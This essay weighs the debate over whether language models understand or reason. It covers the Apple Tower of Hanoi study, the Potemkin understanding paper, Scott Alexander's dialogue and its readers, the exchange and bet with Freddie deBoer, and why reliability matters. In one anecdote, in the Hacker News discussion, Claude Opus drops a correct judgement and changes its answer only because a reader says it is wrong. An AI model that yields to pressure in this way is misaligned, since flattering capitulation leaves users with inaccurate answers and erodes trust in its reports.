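In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models solved small towers, but their accuracy collapsed by about ten discs, even when the researchers gave them the method.

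Critics soon found faults in the design. The solutions for the tallest towers could be too long for a model to write, and some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution. One rebuttal began as a joke and listed the model Claude Opus as an author, but Malek and colleagues considered some of its points legitimate. They also saw a similar decline in accuracy on their own tasks as the tasks became longer.

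They suggested that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it gets all N moves right with probability p^N. With p = 0.999, the chance of a perfect solution is about 77% for eight discs, 36% for ten and less than 2% for twelve. A model that errs once in a thousand moves would therefore seem to lose the ability to reason at around ten discs, even though its accuracy on each move had stayed the same.

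Many people responded to the Apple paper by saying that humans also fail at the Tower of Hanoi when there are many discs. Marcus agreed that many would go wrong with eight, but answered that people invented computers to do long, tedious problems reliably, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. He added that the output limit could not explain models' failures at eight discs, because the 255 moves fit comfortably within it. Reliability is a reasonable demand to make of a product, but by the parity argument, a model's failure at eight discs doesn't show that it lacks understanding, since many people would fail too.

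### Hard problems solved, easy ones missed

A reader of the dialogue on Astral Codex Ten raised a more serious objection, arguing that humans can do easy problems and struggle with harder versions, while AI often does the hard version and fails the easy one. The reader wrote that many people would get the bricks and feathers question wrong, but nobody who could win gold at a mathematics olympiad would. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that AI systems have won such medals. In 2026 they also proved theorems that had been open for decades, which makes their silly mistakes look even stranger.

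The psychologist Steven Pinker concluded in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* that if a model fails at something people do easily, it may lack a mechanism that human minds have. But he added that a machine can match or exceed a natural ability while working differently, as aeroplanes do.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns the objection into a formal argument. A short exam can test whether a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the error. The paper uses the term "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that only a person who understands the concept could answer correctly.

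The keystone questions rule out every way that people misinterpret a concept, so a person who answers them all correctly must have the right interpretation. The same is true of language models if they interpret the concept in the same ways people do. But if models can misunderstand it in ways that people never do, a model could pass and still have the concept wrong. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages.

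"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. It used definitions as the keystones, meaning the questions that would show a person understood the concept. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time on each of two tasks, producing an example and editing one. For recognising examples, the failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, or about 28% wrong answers. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write one, and then correctly judged that its words did not rhyme.

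In a second experiment, models wrote questions about a concept, answered them, sometimes slightly wrong on purpose, and then graded the answers. About 31% of the time, the grade didn't match whether the answer was supposed to be correct. The researchers treat this rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model can also mark its own mistakes as correct.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objected that students also memorise definitions they cannot use, and that the researchers had not measured how often people fail the same tasks. The critic guessed that the human rate was probably below 20–30%. The post also accused the researchers of inflating their results by doubling them, and halved all three failure rates. The researchers say they doubled only the rate for recognising examples.

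The missing human baseline is a weakness because the premise about people is doubtful. Tversky and Kahneman gave a longer form of the Linda question to Stanford doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory, and 85% ranked Linda being a feminist bank teller as more probable than her being a bank teller. These students could surely have stated the rule they broke, so people, like models, can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it.

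Some of the models' errors resemble human ones, and others don't. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 models on 383 problems and found an overlap between their errors and known human fallacies. Some people use statistics to judge that someone is more likely to be a man, then condemn another person for the same judgement, and *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a similar inconsistency in models. But in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models meant to stand in for people failed to reproduce some human biases. In a vaccine scenario that tests whether people judge harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, while the five models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. F_l and F_h therefore seem to overlap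 without being equal, which is enough for the paper's warning about exams to hold.

Alexander answered the olympiad objection with a joke about writing a sophisticated comedy and getting the text bubbles wrong. The objector replied that these were different skills, and was right, because arranging text bubbles is not an easy version of writing a comedy. Other readers found closer parallels. One had a doctorate in mathematics and had got the Linda question wrong over breakfast. Another had done all the calculus in a quiz correctly and then written that 1 × 2 = 3. A third pointed out that people judge difficulty by what is hard for people. Five-dimensional noughts and crosses has simple rules and only about 250 squares, fewer than Go, but most people can hardly think about it.

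These examples, like that of the Stanford students, show that experts do miss easy problems in their own field. But the mathematician saw the mistake after looking again, whereas the reasoning models that Malek and colleagues tested worked through the easy puzzles before answering and still missed at least a quarter of them. If people given the same puzzles and time to think did much better, critics would have the kind of relevant difference that the parity argument requires. That difference may not last, though, since GPT-4o scored 56 points lower on the easy puzzles than on the famous ones, while o3 scored only 13 points lower.

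## How was the essay received, and which objections hold?

Most readers liked the essay. Alexander said in the comments that 11,000 people had read it in one hour and that the response was overwhelmingly positive. On 2 September 2025 The Volokh Conspiracy posted excerpts and told its readers to read the whole thing. One admirer enjoyed it despite believing that AI will never think. Another, who spends time among independent game developers, was relieved to see someone push back against the hostility to AI that had become almost universal there.

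The comment section was very long, and much of the debate had little to do with language models. Readers disputed whether anyone can be completely certain that 2 is a prime number, and whether the serpent in Genesis told the truth. A university philosophy teacher called the essay the worst post in the blog's history, arguing that its analogy fails because there is no God and evolution designs nothing. Someone replied that nobody designs the inner workings of a neural network either, since they come from training.

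A similar piece, *LLM Problems Observed in Humans*, appeared in January 2026. Its author complains that people miss the point of a conversation and cling to their mistakes, and finds models better company. Readers in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage disagreed about whether the piece was satire. One asked Claude Opus, which said it was not, then changed its answer when the reader said that was wrong.

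Another reader in that discussion argued for judging humans and models by the same standard. If humans would also fail a test of intelligence, the reader said, then either humans are not intelligent or the test does not measure intelligence. Someone replied that models would fail every time and humans only sometimes. This claim about error rates needs a human baseline, which neither side had.

### The exchange with Freddie deBoer

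The essayist Freddie deBoer objected to God's line about making clay think. He wrote that language models don't think. In his account, they learn statistical relationships between tokens and produce whichever token is likely to come next. They cannot practise deduction, and they don't know how an answer will end when they begin it. He quoted Google's Gemini describing itself in much the same way. He also defended two labels that annoy enthusiasts, "stochastic parrot" and "Chinese room". The first means a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. The second comes from John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing the language.

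DeBoer thought the essay's form hid a weak argument. Without God and the devil, he argued, it would just be Alexander asking people to stop criticising his shiny toy. He wrote that people can question the Industrial Revolution without anyone getting upset. If a "Singularity" (a runaway transformation of the world by AI) happens, nobody will need to argue about it, just as nobody needs to argue about whether there has been an earthquake. He said he could see the Industrial Revolution from his window, and would believe in an AI revolution when he could see that too.

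Alexander first replied with the comparison to gene-spreaders. He added that learning to multiply helps a model predict the next token in a multiplication. He then asked what deBoer would need to find inside a model to call it thinking. Finally, he wrote in capital letters that he was not claiming that AI was already bigger than the Industrial Revolution or that a singularity had occurred. He compared himself to someone who looked at steam engines in 1765 and foresaw what they would lead to.

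In February 2026 Alexander expanded the first reply into a full post, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He describes human learning as a process nested inside evolution. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction, but the genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so it builds a brain that learns. On a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. In Alexander's analogy, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding. A person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction or about predicting the next sensation, and Alexander sees no more reason to suppose that a model doing a sum is thinking about token frequencies.

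His best evidence is a study by Anthropic of how its model Claude breaks lines of text. The model has to count the characters already on the line and compare that count with the usual line length. Claude represents the counts along a coiled curve in about six internal dimensions, and compares two counts by rotating one curve against another. A single dimension would be too coarse, and a separate one for each position would require 100 dimensions for a line of 100 characters. Breaking a line is literally next-token prediction, yet Claude does it with a geometric method that nobody programmed.

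This refutes the inference that models cannot reason because they are trained to predict. It does not establish that models think, since a system can measure the length of a line without understanding the words in it. DeBoer's claim that a model never knows where its answer is going was also too strong. Other Anthropic research, which Alexander linked in his reply, found that Claude picks candidate rhymes for a line of verse before it starts writing the line.

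Gemini's description of itself is weak evidence, because models learn how to describe themselves from what people write about them and from what their developers reward. A reader quoted Grok, another model, describing itself as able to form new insights beyond statistical patterns, and deBoer would hardly have accepted that description.

DeBoer's argument about earthquakes works against anyone who says the revolution has already arrived, but not against a forecast, because a forecast is about something that hasn't happened yet. But a reader's point about steam helps deBoer. Simple steam devices existed in antiquity and changed almost nothing for well over a thousand years. An impressive machine is therefore not enough to predict a revolution, and a forecaster in 1765 had to judge coal mines and metalworking as well as engines.

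In February 2026 deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy within three years, according to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. *zeshen s shortform*, on LessWrong, lists the conditions that must all hold on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. For example, US unemployment must be no higher than 18%, output must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, and no occupational category in the official statistics may have lost half its jobs.

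Zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except the last, because some categories are tiny. Arnold Kling raised the same worry in *AI and the Economy*. Apart from that condition, Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, but he expected many or all of the limits to be broken within six or eight years. DeBoer said he set the unemployment figure so high because the rate had reached 15% a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI.

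The bet tests less of the disagreement than it seems to, because deBoer could win easily without contradicting Alexander's forecast. In *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, Alexander gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge work by 2034. He thought it as likely as not that AI would then take at least another ten years to actually do half of that work.

### Objections to the satire itself

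Several readers complained that the essay avoids the serious critics. One compared it to Richard Dawkins ridiculing what people say as they leave Sunday Mass instead of debating a theologian. This is usually called attacking a weak man. Unlike a straw man, a weak man is a bad argument that someone has actually made, but the opponents have better ones.

The essay's defenders answered that people actually hear these arguments, from friends and all over the internet, and that a parody has to use material its audience will recognise. That is a fair defence of writing the essay, because common arguments influence more people than good ones do, and someone ought to answer them. But the essay answers only the people who make those arguments. It does not address the objections that models cannot go on learning after their training, or that a new crop variety has to grow in a field however fast anyone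 thinks. Another reader wanted the essay to cover the dangers of mass unemployment and human extinction. Those are different criticisms of AI, and the essay strengthens them if anything, because a machine that really is intelligent is more dangerous than one that only babbles.

God's closing speech drew a separate complaint. After an hour of specific charges from Iblis, God tells him that the urge to prod a thing until it breaks is a character flaw. One sceptical reader called this an accurate portrait of how AI's supporters argue, and added that there would have been outrage if a sceptic had drawn it. The objection holds, because Iblis could be a bitter snob and still be right about the bricks. Alexander may have meant God to look evasive here, as he does earlier, and one reader wondered whether the character was a parody of executives like Altman that was too subtle to notice. But nothing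 in the speech undermines what God says, and many readers took it as sincere.

A better complaint, close to the one God makes, is that some critics say AI will never do a certain task, and when AI does it, they name another without admitting that the first prediction failed. Anyone can check this against what the critics said and when, without a theory about what they secretly want.

The objection about sympathy is more fundamental. In the story God stands for humans and humans stand for AI, so a reader who sympathises with God's defence of humanity is being led to defend AI. One reader found this "a little perverse". Most of the sceptics this reader had talked to disliked AI because they cared about people. They feared it would damage what they valued in human life and so played down its abilities, which the reader thought was a mistake. Their motive is close to the opposite of a desire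 to hate everything. Another reader thought it dangerous to encourage people to see AI systems as humanity's children at all.

Alexander is himself wary of AI. In *My AI Opinions* he gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity, and the God of his dialogue says that children with bad values are trouble. Even so, in the final speech Alexander appeals to readers' affection for people to encourage affection for AI, without giving a reason to transfer it. This objection doesn't affect the comparison of test failures in the first half, which would work just as well if God and Iblis were both indifferent to the outcome.

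### Understanding a machine and relying on it

Some reasons for judging machines more strictly than people apply regardless of who scores better on a riddle. They mostly concern whether to rely on a model, which is a separate question from whether it understands anything. For example, no hospital should employ a brilliant surgeon who turns up drunk one day in fifty, even though she understands surgery.

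Advertising is the simplest of these reasons. One reader excused a model's arithmetic errors by admitting to making mistakes with a calculator within reach. Another asked whether the standard was now a lazy commenter instead of someone with a PhD, and suggested that perhaps Altman had meant PhD-level intelligence on unfamiliar subjects after a glass of wine or two. A company that sells expertise invites comparison with experts, and cannot defend its product by pointing to people who answered too quickly. If the product falls short, the advertisement was false, but that doesn't settle whether the model understands arithmetic.

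People also have a lifetime's practice in judging other people. One reader said this relies on shared motives and fears, subconscious tells, and the assumption that someone will go on behaving as before. Con artists still succeed, but these judgements are good enough for daily life, and few of them carry over to a language model. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made a related argument in IEEE Spectrum in January 2025. Human mistakes tend to cluster at the edge of what a person knows, and often come with signs of doubt or tiredness. Institutions have built their safeguards around these patterns. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers. Someone who makes mistakes in calculus will still know that cabbages don't eat goats, but this is less safe to assume of a model, because its mistakes are scattered across easy and hard subjects and it makes them with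 the same confidence as its correct answers.

Schneier and Sanders recommend safeguards suited to models rather than concluding that models are useless. One such safeguard is asking a model the same question many times in different words, which would exasperate a person. They also note that people share some of models' oddities, including sensitivity to how a question is phrased.

Accountability is harder to replace. Doctors know they can lose their licence and reputation over a bad mistake. Since a model has neither to lose, the responsibility has to rest with the company that built it or the hospital that used it.

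When many people rely on one model, they can all make the same mistake. Suppose that 1,000 doctors each have an independent 1% chance of getting a certain question wrong. About ten of them will, and their colleagues may notice. Now suppose that all 1,000 follow a single model that gets 1% of such questions wrong and always gives the same answer. The average is still ten errors per question, but the errors all fall on one question in 100, which every doctor gets wrong. In practice, copies of a model often disagree, and one reader reported that having a second copy check the first improves accuracy considerably. A developer can also correct a fault in every copy at once, while a medical school can't do the same for doctors.

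A reader in the thread offered to build a moderator for the blog's comments that would agree with Alexander's decisions more than 95% of the time. Another objected that one wrong decision in twenty would soon get most of the regulars banned. If every comment carried a 5% risk of a wrongful ban, someone who posted 50 comments would have only about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of avoiding one. The first reader had meant 95% agreement on comments that users had already flagged, and doubted that Alexander would agree with himself 99.9% of the time if he judged them again on another day. Both readers were right, because a model could be as good a judge as a second human and still make too many mistakes to moderate every comment unsupervised.

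Readers also disagreed about how models' learning compares with children's. One thought models useless wherever they lack millions of examples, while a child who has practised three-digit sums can go on to add eight-digit numbers. Others answered that the child has had years of continuous sight, sound and teaching. One of them calculated that a well-known collection of training images takes up about as much storage as ten years of television-quality video, and added that a model trained on it draws much better than a ten-year-old.

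The stronger version of the objection concerns learning after training. A reader pointed out that a new McDonald's employee picks up the basic tasks in minutes, whereas a model's internal settings stay fixed once developers have finished with it. The real Patel argued much the same in June 2025, saying that large companies had not transformed their work with language models because it is hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of them. This limitation affects which jobs a model can take over, but it is weak evidence about whether the model understands what it has already learned, since someone can take ten years to learn French and still speak it.

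### Which objections the results weaken

One reader used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to argue that thinking faster has limits. If his brain were sped up a thousand times, he wrote, he would just fail to prove it a thousand times faster, and he did not see why language models should be different. Another reader replied that with so much time he would spend a year learning all of mathematics and a second year developing whatever was missing. The first doubted that any amount of time would turn him into the mathematician Terence Tao. His argument applies to a model that only gets faster, but developers also train new models that can do more.

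The olympiad medals of summer 2025 are better evidence about ability. One reader thought a language model had only supplied ideas to a separate theorem-proving program. Another replied that this had been true a year earlier, but that the new results came from language models alone, which wrote many candidate solutions and chose the best.

Olympiad solutions are proofs, so the medals count against deBoer's claim that models cannot practise deduction, at least as a claim about what they can produce. They also weaken the objection that a model can only rearrange its training data, because the olympiad sets new problems every year. Another reader had given a seemingly fair reason to forgive human blunders but not a machine's, which was that humans had made great discoveries and AI had not yet made one. The medals do not meet this objection, because the people who set the problems already knew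 the solutions. Meeting it would take a result that is new to everyone. A mathematician in the thread expected great progress on formal proofs from combining human direction, language models and other software.

Reliability is a separate issue, and it matters least in mathematics, where a proof checker can discard invalid proofs. A model that finds a valid proof in only 1% of independent attempts has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts. Nobody has such a checker for a diagnosis or a promise made to a customer.

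In mid-2026, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* still listed complex real-world work among the main gaps in what models can do. It describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Alexander conceded in June that AI systems remain confused and prone to hallucinate, and that their usefulness is growing faster than their common sense, which he measures by the stupidest mistake they ever make.
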